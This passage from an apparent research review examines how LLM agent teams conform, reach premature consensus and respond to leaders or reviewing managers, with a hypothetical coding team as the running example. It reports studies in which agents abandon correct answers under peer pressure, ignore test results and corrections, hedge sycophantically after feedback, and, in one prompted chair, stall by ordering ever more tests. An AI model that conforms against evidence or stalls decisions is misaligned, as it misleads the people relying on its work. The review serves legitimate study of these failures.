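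These results change how to read BenchForm's average of 23.5 per cent, which combines ordinary wavering, the effect of reading a wrong answer, and whatever the presence of other agents adds. Without a version of the test that has no speakers, nobody can say how much of that figure is conformity in the strict sense. It may still predict how often an agent in a team will abandon a correct answer. But if the repeated text causes most of the effect, hiding who wrote it will help little, while keeping the others' conclusions out of an agent's context should help a lot. An agent's notes or an automatic summary could also have the same effect as other agents' messages if they keep repeating that the design is sound.

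Hu and Qu read each answer directly from the next-word probabilities, so the models had no chance to reason. The wrong answer was also the one the model already ranked just below the correct one. Given how much reasoning helped in the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, 66.5 per cent is probably far too high for a capable agent that reasons before it answers.

Attribution mattered more when the apparent source was the agent itself. Batra and colleagues relabelled another agent's message as the model's own previous answer, with the wording unchanged. This multiplied the odds of the model choosing the message's answer over the alternative by 2 to 4. The effect could help explain why agreement lasts, because once the third shop agent has endorsed the patch, its next context presents the endorsement as its own opinion. However, Xiao and Yu found no such effect in their search agents, so it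 may not extend to records of work.

### When a small lean becomes a consensus

Agents that give way easily don't always end up agreeing, because some may move in one direction while others move in the opposite one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapted a model from the physics of magnets to work out when a group tips towards one side. Each agent chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1, and m is the average score. In a large group of identical agents, the average in the next round is

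m′ = tanh[(λz·m + b) / T],

where tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. The individual bias b is an agent's own lean towards one option, λ is its conformity, and z is the number of other agents whose answers it sees. T stands for noise, which Okawa controls through the sampling temperature, a setting that determines how randomly an LLM chooses its words.

Bias tilts the first answers in one direction, conformity strengthens whichever lean the group already has, and noise pushes the group back towards an even split. If λz/T is above about 1, agreement grows faster than noise breaks it up.

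For example, let +1 mean continuing with the plan, and set λz = 1 and b = 0.1. With low noise (T = 0.5), 60 per cent of the agents favour continuing in the first round, followed by 77, 93 and 98 per cent in the next three. With high noise (T = 2), the share starts at about 52 per cent and never rises above 55 per cent. The starting point can also outweigh the agents' bias towards continuing. If three-quarters of the low-noise group had begun in favour of stopping, more than 95 per cent would eventually have favoured stopping. In teams of three to ten, the change from disagreement to consensus is more gradual and chance plays a larger part.

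Okawa tested the model on choices with no correct answer, such as whether to give a set of tasks to Jane or John, so that any consensus had to reflect a bias. At low temperatures, weak preferences became nearly unanimous within a few rounds. Agents that recommended investments behaved similarly. At a temperature of 0.1, their initial preference for American shares became a consensus after one or two rounds of discussion, and their portfolios earned less than at higher temperatures.

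Mixing models weakened the consensus but didn't prevent it. Teams of three copies of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek finished with average scores between −0.7 and 0.5, depending on how strongly Okawa had biased them. Teams with one agent of each model finished between −0.5 and 0.2. One reason, according to the formula, is that models with different biases and levels of conformity tip at different points, so their combined response is smoother.

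The number of agents also affects how predictable the outcome is. In the study by Flint et al., agents met in random pairs, and each picked one of two words, scoring points if they matched. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, agents settled on the word the model favoured in 60 per cent of runs in groups of three, 72 per cent in groups of ten, 98 per cent in groups of 100 and every run in groups of 1,000. Small groups often settled on whichever word gained an early lead by chance, while large groups followed the model's built-in tendencies. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

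Flint and colleagues rewarded agents for matching, whereas a coding team should put a working program ahead of agreement. Still, their result suggests that the shop team's commitment to its design could be partly due to chance. If the developers started the same three agents again, the team might settle on a different design and stick to it just as firmly.

### Ten copies of the same model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested whether discussion adds anything to a second look at the problem. They formed teams of ten copies of one small model and gave them difficult mathematics problems and university-level multiple-choice questions. In debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before revising. In one control, the agents revised their answers alone. In the other, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. The most common answer after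 three rounds counted as the team's. The teams solved these percentages of problems:

| Model and task | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, university questions | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
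| Ministral-3-8B, university questions | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, university questions | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Qwen's mathematics score was more than twice as high after debate as with a single answer, but it rose at least as much in the controls, where Qwen read no relevant messages. Debate did worse than revising alone in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance, and it used two to three times as much text.

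On the university questions, Qwen's teams agreed more after a debate but were right less often. An average of 90 per cent of the agents agreed after debating, compared with 82 per cent after revising alone. Ministral's collapse in mathematics had a different cause. Its agents abandoned a correct answer 70 per cent of the time after reading the others' messages, and agreement fell as well, so the messages seem to have confused them more than they persuaded them. The set-up may have contributed, because Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each message's reasoning to 140 tokens (roughly 100 words) and allowed only 350 tokens for each mathematics answer.

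Two variations with Qwen suggest that conformity is hard to eliminate through design. In mathematics, agents that read only two messages adopted the previous round's most common answer 69 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for agents that read nine. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made the agents' first answers more varied, as you would expect from Okawa's model, but agents adopted the most common answer slightly more often in mathematics and slightly less often on the university questions.

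Batra and colleagues found that debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers, by 1.2 percentage points for two of their models and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 points for the third. However, debating teams were unanimously wrong more often than teams whose agents reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When agents began with a two-to-one split and ended up unanimous, they settled on the first-round majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases.

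Longer discussions left even less disagreement. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 per cent of the teams that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent when the agents reconsidered alone. Batra and colleagues calculated that three debating agents were by then equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. In the earlier voting model, this corresponds to a correlation r of 0.90 to 0.97, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for agents that reconsidered alone. A rule that lets any one agent stop the plan could therefore lose most of its benefit if the agents vote only after a long discussion.

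### What failed discussions have in common

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures in 3,211 discussions that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. The tasks included medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and one discussion could belong to several categories. Premature consensus, in which agents agree without independently checking the answer, appeared in 59.6 per cent of the discussions. In 33.2 per cent, the group kept an early answer or interpretation even after someone had offered a correction. Another category, in which an early answer or a dominant agent set the group's direction from the start, covered 571 discussions.

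Discussions can succeed even when agents agree without checking. On the six sets of tasks that didn't involve programming, Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 71 per cent of failed discussions and 20 per cent of successful ones. The true gap may be smaller, because an LLM assigned the labels using different instructions for the two groups. For failed discussions, it was told that the discussion had gone wrong, which may have encouraged it to find a cause.

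New errors were most frequent in the second round, when the agents first read one another's answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, saw a similar jump when one LLM judged pairs of answers and another criticised its verdicts. With one pairing of models, swapping the order of the two answers left the verdict unchanged 77 per cent of the time before the exchange, 62 per cent after the first round and 64 per cent after the third. Ma and colleagues interpret the drop as discussion strengthening the judge's biases, but more random verdicts would have a similar effect.

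In the failed discussions, agents were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool result after a premature consensus, and 1.6 times as likely to ignore a correction, as agents at the same stage of discussions without one. A failed test is a tool result, so a coding team that has agreed too early on a design may pay less attention to the evidence against it. This is only a correlation, since difficult problems could cause both the premature consensus and the later errors.

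The agents' confidence gives little warning that their answer is wrong. It rose by 10.5 points out of 100 during discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points when the final answer was correct. Average confidence at the end was 89 for wrong answers and 93 for correct ones.

### When discussion corrects a mistake

Agents' readiness to give way can also spread a correct answer. In Hu and Qu's experiment, the models corrected 63 per cent of their wrong answers when the inserted statements were correct and not attributed to any speaker. In the ten-agent mathematics debates, Qwen's agents corrected 19 per cent of their wrong answers from one round to the next and abandoned only 7 per cent of their correct ones.

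*Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits Du and colleagues with showing that debate improves factual accuracy and reasoning. It also describes a later study by Choi and colleagues, which found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently when the answers were combined in the same way. Much of the benefit attributed to debate may therefore have come from voting on the answers.

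Two rates show more directly what a discussion does to the first-round majority. Recovery is the share of wrong first-round majorities that the team ends up correcting, and breakage is the share of correct ones that it ends up spoiling. The counts that Pitre and colleagues report imply these percentages:

| Task | Recovery | Breakage |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 61 | 5 |
| Questions that combine documents (HotpotQA) | 42 | 12 |
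| General knowledge (MMLU) | 29 | 3 |
| Longer chains of documents (MuSiQue) | 21 | 8 |
| Financial calculations (FinQA) | 20 | 5 |
| Ethical judgements | 11 | 17 |
| All six | 34 | 9 |

Across all six tasks, discussions corrected the first-round majority in about 21 per cent of cases and made a correct majority wrong in about 4 per cent, a net gain of 17 percentage points. Batra and colleagues found a gain of only about one point. Missing answers probably explain part of the difference. Batra and colleagues counted only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer at both the start and the end, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and would have made the initial vote look worse than it was. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues collected, 46 per cent included at least one agent that gave no definite answer. Some of their recoveries may therefore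 be cases in which the team supplied a missing answer, which is easier than abandoning a wrong one. This applies especially to the medical questions, where only about 7 per cent of discussions began with a correct majority.

Access to evidence mattered more than the number of agents. On the two tasks that required several documents, letting agents retrieve the relevant text cut the failure rate from 75 to 36 per cent. An agent that finds the decisive passage can show it to the others. Enlarging the team from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and it made the group more likely to override a correct minority.

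On ethical questions, where an agent has no such passage to cite, discussion corrected a wrong first-round majority in 3 per cent of cases and replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 12 per cent. Discussing whether to abandon a half-working design may also do more harm than good, since a test result rarely settles that question.

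## What a leader with the final say changes

In a flat team, discussion usually confirms whatever most agents thought at the start. A leader with the final say can overrule the majority, so the team persists for about as long as its leader would. Whether that is longer than a flat team would persist depends on whether the leader favors continuing or stopping, and on how easily the other agents can persuade it otherwise.

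When each of the three shop agents has a 60 per cent chance of recognising that the design is failing, a majority vote and a single leader do about equally well (65 and 60 per cent, as calculated earlier). If one agent is stubborn and has only a 10 per cent chance of voting to stop, a team that votes sees its chance of stopping fall only to 41 per cent, because the other two can still outvote the stubborn agent. If the stubborn agent leads the team, the chance falls to 10 per cent. If it only advises another leader, its stubbornness may not matter.

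Three copies of one model with the same context would tend to favor the same decision, so giving one of them the final say would change little in itself. But a leader usually has a different prompt from the other agents and may receive different information.

Having the final say doesn't make a leader independent of its team either. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that gathers its peers' views and then decides alone. The agent was less accurate when more of its peers opposed the right answer, and when those peers were more capable or argued at greater length. A leader that reads forty rounds of arguments for the shop design might therefore decide much as a flat team would.

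### The same evidence under different chairs

*Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how much a leader's instructions can change a decision. The study simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy (compression of the spinal cord caused by wear in the neck). Several agents first reported the case and assessed its risks. The researchers generated these statements once and reused them word for word, so the evidence was the same in every run. A deputy then proposed options, a rehabilitation physician argued for treatment without surgery, and the chair alone made the decision.

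Only the prompts of the chair and the deputy varied. A neutral chair could run the meeting as it liked. A consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, an autocratic one had to rule quickly and brush objections aside, and an avoidant one had to dwell on risks and seek further evidence. Each version ran three times per case. The first two columns of figures give percentages of runs, and the last two give percentages of cases:

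| Chair | Operate now | More tests first | All three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57 | 42 | 50 | 25 |
| Consultative | 52 | 48 | 40 | 25 |
| Autocratic | 93 | 7 | 85 | 81 |
| Avoidant | 2 | 95 | 90 | 86 |

The effects were similar when Bai and colleagues reworded the prompts or switched the chair and deputy to another model, but they ran those checks only once on each of ten cases. The chair still planned surgery in 88 to 100 per cent of runs, so the prompts mainly changed whether it would operate immediately.

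Every version had a chair, so the experiment doesn't show whether a department without one would have decided better. It also can't isolate the effect of the chair's own prompt, because the deputy under an autocratic chair had instructions to offer one cautious option and soften its disagreement. That deputy raised 1.0 objections per run, compared with 3.4 under a neutral chair.

A decisive leader could scrap the shop design after one bad test as easily as insist on keeping it, so these results should be applied to failing plans with care. The avoidant chair is more worrying. Its prompt told it to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3 per cent of runs. It usually put off the decision and ordered more tests, 5.1 per run compared with the neutral chair's 2.8. In a coding team, work normally continues until someone stops it, so a leader that keeps asking for more evidence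 would prolong the plan without ever deciding in its favour.

Bai and colleagues also tested prompts that described only the chair's personality. These produced weaker effects in the same direction, with 77.5 per cent of runs ending in immediate surgery under the autocratic chair and 15 per cent under the avoidant one. Although the autocratic chair was described as tending to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view, it left 50 per cent of the neurologist's warning signs unaddressed, the same as the neutral chair. The share rose to 72 per cent only when the prompt gave explicit rules of conduct. A domineering personality in the prompt may therefore be enough to make an LLM leader commit early, but not to make it ignore evidence against its decision.

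### Why the runs agreed more often

A chair that gives nearly every patient the same answer will often repeat that answer when a case is rerun, even if it fits the patient badly. Some developers of clinical AI systems treat this agreement between runs as a sign of reliability, and by that measure the autocratic and avoidant chairs look much better than the neutral one.

The autocratic chair chose immediate surgery in 93.3 per cent of runs and more tests in the other 6.7 per cent. If it had drawn its rulings at random in those proportions, three runs would have agreed with probability

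0.933³ + 0.067³ ≈ 0.81.

The actual figure was 85 per cent, about 4 points higher. The neutral chair's runs agreed in 50 per cent of cases, 25 points more than chance predicts. Bai and colleagues also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.31 for the neutral and avoidant chairs and 0.20 for the autocratic one. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. So the autocratic and avoidant prompts reduced variation between runs by pushing almost every case towards the same ruling.

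One patient was a 75-year-old man whose walking had worsened for two years. He had a compressed spinal cord, and scans also suggested a build-up of fluid in his brain. The neutral chair chose surgery in one run, treatment without surgery in another and more tests in the third. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation in all three runs and never mentioned the fluid. In the published report, surgeons operated on the neck first. The man's walking kept getting worse over the next year, and they then treated the fluid.

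Developers could make the same mistake with a coding team. If they rerun it ten times and its leader keeps the design every time, they have learned how the leader behaves, but not whether the design is worth keeping.

### How a leader can end the search too soon

A leader may change how long a team searches for a better plan even if the leader knows no more than the other members. *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation* (Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam, 2023) showed this with a computer simulation in which simple learning agents, not LLMs, had to find a good option and settle on the same one.

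In the basic version, seven agents repeatedly choose among seven options. The best option is worth 1, and the others have random values, usually lower. An agent's payoff in each round is

v · [1 − χ(1 − F)],

where v is the value of the option it chose and F is the share of the other agents that chose the same one. The number χ, between 0 and 1, sets how much coordination matters. At χ = 0 only the option's value counts, while at χ = 1 an agent that chooses alone earns nothing.

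After each round, agents update their ratings of the options based on what they earned. In a flat team, each agent then gives equal weight to its own ratings and the average of everyone else's. In a led team, the leader ignores the others' ratings, while the other six agents combine ratings as they would in a flat team. Agents in a third group, the crowd, never share ratings.

Flat teams did best when coordination didn't matter. When it did, led teams earned the most over the first 50 rounds, but crowds overtook them in the long run. Flat teams were slow because averaging opinions makes them vaguer as well as more similar. Suppose one agent rates option A at 0.9 and option B at 0.1, and another rates them the other way round. After averaging, both rate each option at 0.5. They agree but have no preference, so they choose at random and pick the same option only half the time. If the first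 agent is a leader and keeps its ratings, the second moves to 0.5 for both options, then to 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, then to 0.8 and 0.2. Both soon choose A, although the leader had no better reason for its opinion than the other agent did.

That speed is also a risk, because a team that settles on a worse option can have trouble leaving it. Suppose χ = 1 and all seven agents have settled on an option worth 0.6. An agent that tries the best option alone earns nothing, so that option looks worthless. If four agents switch together, each has three of the six others with it and earns only 0.5. At least five must switch in the same round to earn more than 0.6. Changing the design of a half-built program is similar, because one agent that starts writing for the new design only breaks the others' code.

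The leader in this simulation influences opinions but has no authority to order everyone to switch plans. An LLM leader with that authority might free a team that is stuck on a plan because its members agreed early, but it would have to doubt the plan first. Koçak and colleagues found that the best leader ignored its teammates' opinions completely but kept learning from results. Teams with a leader did significantly worse only when the leader stopped learning from its own experience. An LLM leader that plans the shop's code but never sees the test output is in a similar position.

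The simulation is a poorer guide to flat LLM teams. Its flat teams keep switching between options because their members' preferences stay weak, whereas Batra and colleagues' debating agents were nearly always unanimous after twelve rounds. An LLM agent that reads two arguments for A and one for B will often adopt A outright instead of settling on a rating in between. The simulation therefore doesn't show that equal LLM agents are better at keeping their options open.

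### A leader that runs the discussion

A leader can also decide when a discussion ends. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (Kwak, 2026) compared several rules for deciding this in teams of three LLM agents. The agents first answered each question independently, and Kwak reused those answers under every rule, so any difference in results came from what happened afterwards. The leader was a software controller that followed a fixed rule and could instruct agents to explore another approach, revise an answer or accept it. It did not answer the questions itself, and every team combined its agents' answers in the same way.

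Kwak based the main controller rules on theories of human leadership. The accept-or-revise controller checks answers against a standard and closes the discussion once two of the three agents agree. The shared-goal controller gives the agents a common aim and assigns each a different line of reasoning. The reopening controller looks for disagreement, orders another round of exploration if it finds any, and otherwise moves to close the discussion. Flat teams discussed the question without a controller.

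The controllers differed most clearly in how often the first-round majority survived. Majority lock-in is the share of cases in which the final answer equals that majority. The table gives percentages, with the range across three open models for AlphaNLI, a set of questions about which explanation of a short story is more plausible. The last two columns combine all three models and four kinds of task:

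| Who runs the discussion | Lock-in, AlphaNLI | Recovery, AlphaNLI | Recovery, all tasks | Breakage, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (flat) | 96–98 | 13–29 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Accept-or-revise controller | 100 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shared-goal controller | 95–99 | 5–20 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Reopening controller | 95–98 | 5–28 | 14.0 | 4.1 |

The accept-or-revise controller never corrected a wrong majority on AlphaNLI. Each question offers two explanations, so three agents that all answer always produce a majority, and the controller then closes the discussion at once. Flat discussion wasn't much better. It corrected 3 of 23 wrong majorities for one model, 7 of 40 for another and 6 of 21 for the third (13 to 29 per cent).

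A controller that reopens discussion recovers more wrong majorities but also spoils more correct ones. Its gain over simply counting the first votes is

P(wrong) × recovery − P(right) × breakage,

where P(wrong) and P(right) are the shares of questions on which the first-round majority was wrong or right. With the reopening controller's rates, this is positive only if the majority is wrong on more than about 23 per cent of questions. Across all the tasks it was wrong on about 30 per cent, so reopening added roughly 1 percentage point of accuracy over the vote, compared with 0.7 for flat discussion.

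Only one of the twelve combinations of model and task showed a clear gain over flat discussion. On questions about socially acceptable behaviour, teams of Llama 4 Scout were right 51 per cent of the time with the reopening controller and 43 per cent without it. From this gain and the many combinations without one, Kwak derived three conditions for a controller to help: the first-round majority must often be wrong, the team must be able to find a better answer, and ordinary discussion must fail to find it.

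One of these was missing in each of Kwak's other tests. On AlphaNLI, the first-round majority was right 87 to 93 per cent of the time, which left little to correct. On moral disputes that had split an online community, neither arrangement recovered more than 4 per cent of wrong majorities, since agents could not work out by arguing which side had slightly more supporters. On hard mathematics, flat teams recovered 41 per cent of wrong majorities with Llama and 76 per cent with Gemma. Teams under the reopening controller recovered only 28 and 39 per cent, because closing or redirecting the discussion hindered correction.

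The three conditions are plausible, but the evidence for when control helps comes from a single combination. Kwak reports a rank correlation of 0.79 across 24 settings between the accuracy gain over flat discussion and the difference in recovery. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every recovered answer also counts towards accuracy. The reopening rule is better supported by the finding that the same actions chosen at random recovered only 0.9 per cent of wrong majorities.

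Kwak also let an ordinary LLM coordinate the team in its own words, which is closer to how most developers would set up a leader. With Gemma, the team's accuracy fell 6 to 8 points below that of the first-round vote on all four kinds of task. In the one combination where the reopening controller had helped, accuracy was 6 points lower with the coordinator than with the controller.

In the shop team, a leader that accepts any majority would keep the design once two of the three agents favoured another patch. A leader that reopens the question after every two-to-one split would at least give the third agent another chance to argue its case. It is uncertain whether that would get the team to drop the design, because Kwak's agents had no half-finished work to give up and none of their questions involved abandoning a plan.

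### Does the title matter?

A leader's influence may come from its right to decide or from its title. Researchers have mostly tested titles, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two texts was better written. One agent played a member of the general public, and the other played one of nine roles, including judge, leader and expert. The agent playing the member of the public often moved towards the other's verdict. For example, when DeepSeek R1 played both the member of the public and a leader, their agreement on one set of texts rose from 81 to 96 per cent within four turns.

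To separate the effect of the title from that of the arguments, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two members of the public and changed only the second speaker's role. On one set of texts, GPT-4o's first verdict matched the first speaker's 91 per cent of the time when it judged as another member of the public, and 70 per cent when it judged as a leader. Choi and colleagues conclude that authority works mainly because the agent with the title holds its position while the other stays flexible. That fits Barkett's film-rating experiment, in which senior agents changed their ratings less often than junior ones. With DeepSeek R1, however, the leader title lowered agreement less on the same texts and made no difference on a second set.

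Choi and colleagues also conclude that experts and respected figures have more influence than holders of formal rank, such as a judge or a foreman. Their figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1. On one set of texts, DeepSeek R1's agreement rose by about 10 points with both experts and holders of formal rank. On the other, it rose slightly more with holders of formal rank than with experts.

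YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, found that the strength of authority made little difference to how often agents conformed. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents received a private belief that opposed a policy and then discussed the policy in public. The policy had one of five levels of backing, from a casual remark by a few peers to an order from the top. On average, 80 to 88 per cent of the opponents conformed at each level, and conformity was highest with the weakest backing. The levels differed significantly when YS pooled all eight models, but not in six of the models individually.

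This is weaker evidence against an effect of authority than it appears. The prompt that generated the scenarios required dissent to carry a social penalty at every level, so even a casual remark came with pressure to agree. The levels also used different scenarios, and conformity varied considerably by topic. Most importantly, the authority belonged to whoever had endorsed the policy, often someone outside the discussion, and nobody in the group had the right to decide.

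Other researchers do report that status matters. *GILCID* (2026), which measures groupthink among LLM agents, lists group authority as one of the factors that shape it. Bai and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that authority labels increase groupthink. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, models followed wrong answers about simple images more often when the other participants were presented as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) connects such results with social impact theory, in which influence depends on the number, status and closeness of the people exerting it.

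These findings are compatible if LLM agents respond to the speaker's status but barely distinguish between degrees of official backing for a policy. For a team with a leader, the most useful finding is probably that a title can make the leader harder to persuade. This would help when the other agents are mistakenly enthusiastic about the plan, and do harm when the leader is wrong.

### Directive leaders in human groups

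Psychologists studied directive leaders, who push a group towards their own view, long before LLMs existed. Bai and colleagues summarise two laboratory tests of groupthink theory, by Flowers in 1977 and Leana in 1985. Groups under closed or directive leaders considered fewer alternatives and facts than groups under open leaders, and members tended to comply with a preference the leader expressed early.

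Whether a leader improves a group's work also depends on who leads. Koçak and colleagues cite research by Tarakci and colleagues that combined a simulation, a laboratory study and a field study. Differences in power improved a group's performance when the more powerful members were better at the task, and harmed it when they weren't. In a team of identical LLM agents, no member is more competent, so appointing one as leader brings no such benefit unless that agent has better information or tools.

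The groupthink experiments tested how groups reach a decision, not whether they abandon a failing one. But considering fewer alternatives could easily make a group persist longer, because it is likely to underestimate what it could gain by stopping if it never discusses what else it could do. The autocratic chair in the surgical study showed a similar narrowing, ordering only 0.7 tests per run. However, that chair spoke only after its deputy, so Bai and colleagues couldn't test whether an LLM leader that announces its preference first would also silence agents that disagree.

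## What happens when a manager can send work back

A leader with the final say chooses which plan the team follows. A manager that reviews work may have a different power, the power to reject another agent's output and make that agent revise it. A manager with only this second power can't drop a failing plan.

Suppose the shop design is hopeless. Each time the coding agents submit their program, the manager recognises the failure with probability q and sends the program back. If it misses the failure, it approves the program and the work ends. On average, the agents submit the program 1/(1 − q) times, which is 2.5 times at q = 0.6 and 10 times at q = 0.9. A manager that recognises failure more often keeps faulty code out of the shop for longer, but it also prolongs the hopeless work. If the manager instead cancelled the design whenever it recognised the failure, the work would end after one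 submission at any value of q.

### The loop-back experiment

In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested the effect of the power to send work back. They had teams of LLM agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops, using product specifications and customer reviews. For each laptop, a flat team and a hierarchical team each wrote a report. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. The experimenters randomly assigned recent models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to these roles and kept the same assignment for both reports on a laptop. The workers' prompts, tools and data were also the same for both teams.

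In the flat team, the manager passed work along a fixed sequence and could only comment on it. In the hierarchical team, the manager could send work back up to twice per run, with instructions on what to fix. A worker that ignored these instructions faced no penalty.

Five LLM judges then scored every finished report from 1 to 5. Their utility score covered the recommendations, the analysis of causes and the strategic depth, while their clarity score covered structure, coherence and conciseness. The averages were:

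| | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Writing clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Words per report | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens used per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams scored higher than the hierarchical teams on utility (d = 0.42) and clarity (d = 0.34), where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across laptops. Each gap is just under a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The hierarchical teams used 51.5 per cent more tokens. Their reports also contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could", but that is only about two extra words in a typical report.

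### What the writers changed

In 31 of the 43 hierarchical runs, the writer produced more than one draft. First drafts in the hierarchical teams did not differ detectably from the flat teams' reports in hedging, length or vocabulary variety. In the runs with a revision, hedging rose from 3.5 words per thousand in the first draft to 5.4 in the second, and the text grew by 38 words on average. The median revised draft kept 88 per cent of the previous draft, and the most heavily revised one kept 51 per cent. One writer returned its draft unchanged.

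The writers therefore softened claims and added qualifications but did not rethink the analysis. Agachan and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, but the writers may simply have been following instructions. The prompt required the manager to specify what had to be fixed, so a writer that changed only the named passages did what the manager asked.

Some of the hedging may have been an improvement. The critic had a tool that checked claims against the source data and could label them unverified, and adding "may" is a reasonable response to that label. Counting hedging words can't distinguish honest doubt from evasion, and the researchers did not measure whether the reports' analytical claims were true. The judges also scored only finished reports, so we don't know whether they would have preferred the first drafts.

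Feedback also narrowed a model's work in another writing task. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026), Llama 3 8B listed the limitations of research, then tried again after reading a critique. Its coverage of the known limitations fell by 12.62 points, which the paper attributes to the model refining what it had already listed instead of looking for new limitations. A stronger model improved on most quality measures after one round of feedback, but further rounds helped less and sometimes made the output worse.

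If coding agents respond in the same way, a manager that sends back the shop program because two customers can buy the same last item will get a forty-first patch to the same design, perhaps with a more cautious description. This is an inference, since neither task involved a failing plan that the team ought to abandon, and the manager's prompt concerned specific repairs. Coding agents might well produce a new design if the manager asked for one.

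### Authority or revision?

Agachan and colleagues describe their two teams as differing in a single authority link, but the flat team's runs always ended after the critic's review, so its writer never revised. In the hierarchical team, every second draft came after the critic had reviewed the first. The experiment therefore compares a single draft with compulsory revision, and it can't separate the effect of being ordered to revise from the effect of revising. Researchers would need a third kind of team for that, in which the writer receives the same criticism but may ignore it.

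The managers' prompts differed in more than the right to reject work. The hierarchical manager read the team's whole record and could change the order of the steps, while the flat manager read only the latest output and followed a fixed sequence. Either difference could have affected the reports.

Another problem is that the manager decided which work to send back, and it would probably return weak drafts more often. Reports with more revisions could therefore score lower even if revision had no effect. In the 11 runs where the manager sent nothing back, the hierarchical report scored slightly higher than the flat one, though the difference could be due to chance. Across the hierarchical runs, clarity fell by 0.14 points with each additional loop, or by 0.07 without three runs in which the manager requested a third, forbidden revision. Both results suggest that revision made the reports worse,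 but the manager's selection could also explain them. The overall gap between the teams avoids this problem because it includes every laptop, whatever the manager decided.

The judges agreed poorly on the scores. Their agreement was 0.08 to 0.17 for clarity and 0.22 to 0.30 for utility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Comparing two reports on the same laptop removes part of this problem, since a harsh judge is harsh on both. All five judges favoured the flat teams on utility, and that result holds whichever judge is left out. The clarity result is weaker, because it becomes statistically insignificant if any one of three particular judges is left out.

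Two people also compared the reports for 20 laptops without knowing which team had written which. Excluding ties, they preferred the flat team's report in 21 of 39 choices. One person chose it in 14 of 20 and the other in 7 of 19, so this check neither confirms nor contradicts the judges' results.

### Studies that disagree about hierarchy

*Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2025) also found an advantage for flat teams. The flat teams of three, five or seven agents discussed each question and then voted. In the hierarchical teams, a leader gave the other agents instructions, reviewed their answers and made the final decision, even against the majority. Because the leader both directed the work and had the final say, the experiment can't separate the effects of these two powers.

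Flat teams answered correctly more often, by an average of 5.3 percentage points across four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Their lead was 9.5 points on general common sense and 5.9 on questions that need several steps of reasoning, with no clear difference on social situations or hate speech. Muralidharan and colleagues call the common-sense and reasoning results significant, but each compares only four models. With so few, the common-sense result has a two-sided p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the social questions, where the lead is 9.5 points when calculated from the accuracy table but 0.9 in the statistical test.

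Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, reached the opposite conclusion with a team organised like a company. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how much review it needs. A drafter then writes an answer, and a reviewer can ask for changes. A final layer puts the answer into the required form. In the flat version, most of the same roles discuss the question as peers. The scores out of 100 were:

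| Task and model | Flat team | Layered team |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine documents (MuSiQue), GPT-5 mini | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| MuSiQue, GPT-OSS-120B | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 | 32.6 |
| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR), GPT-5 mini | 62.5 | 64.8 |
| MuSR, GPT-OSS-120B | 69.0 | 59.5 |
| MuSR, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 34.0 |
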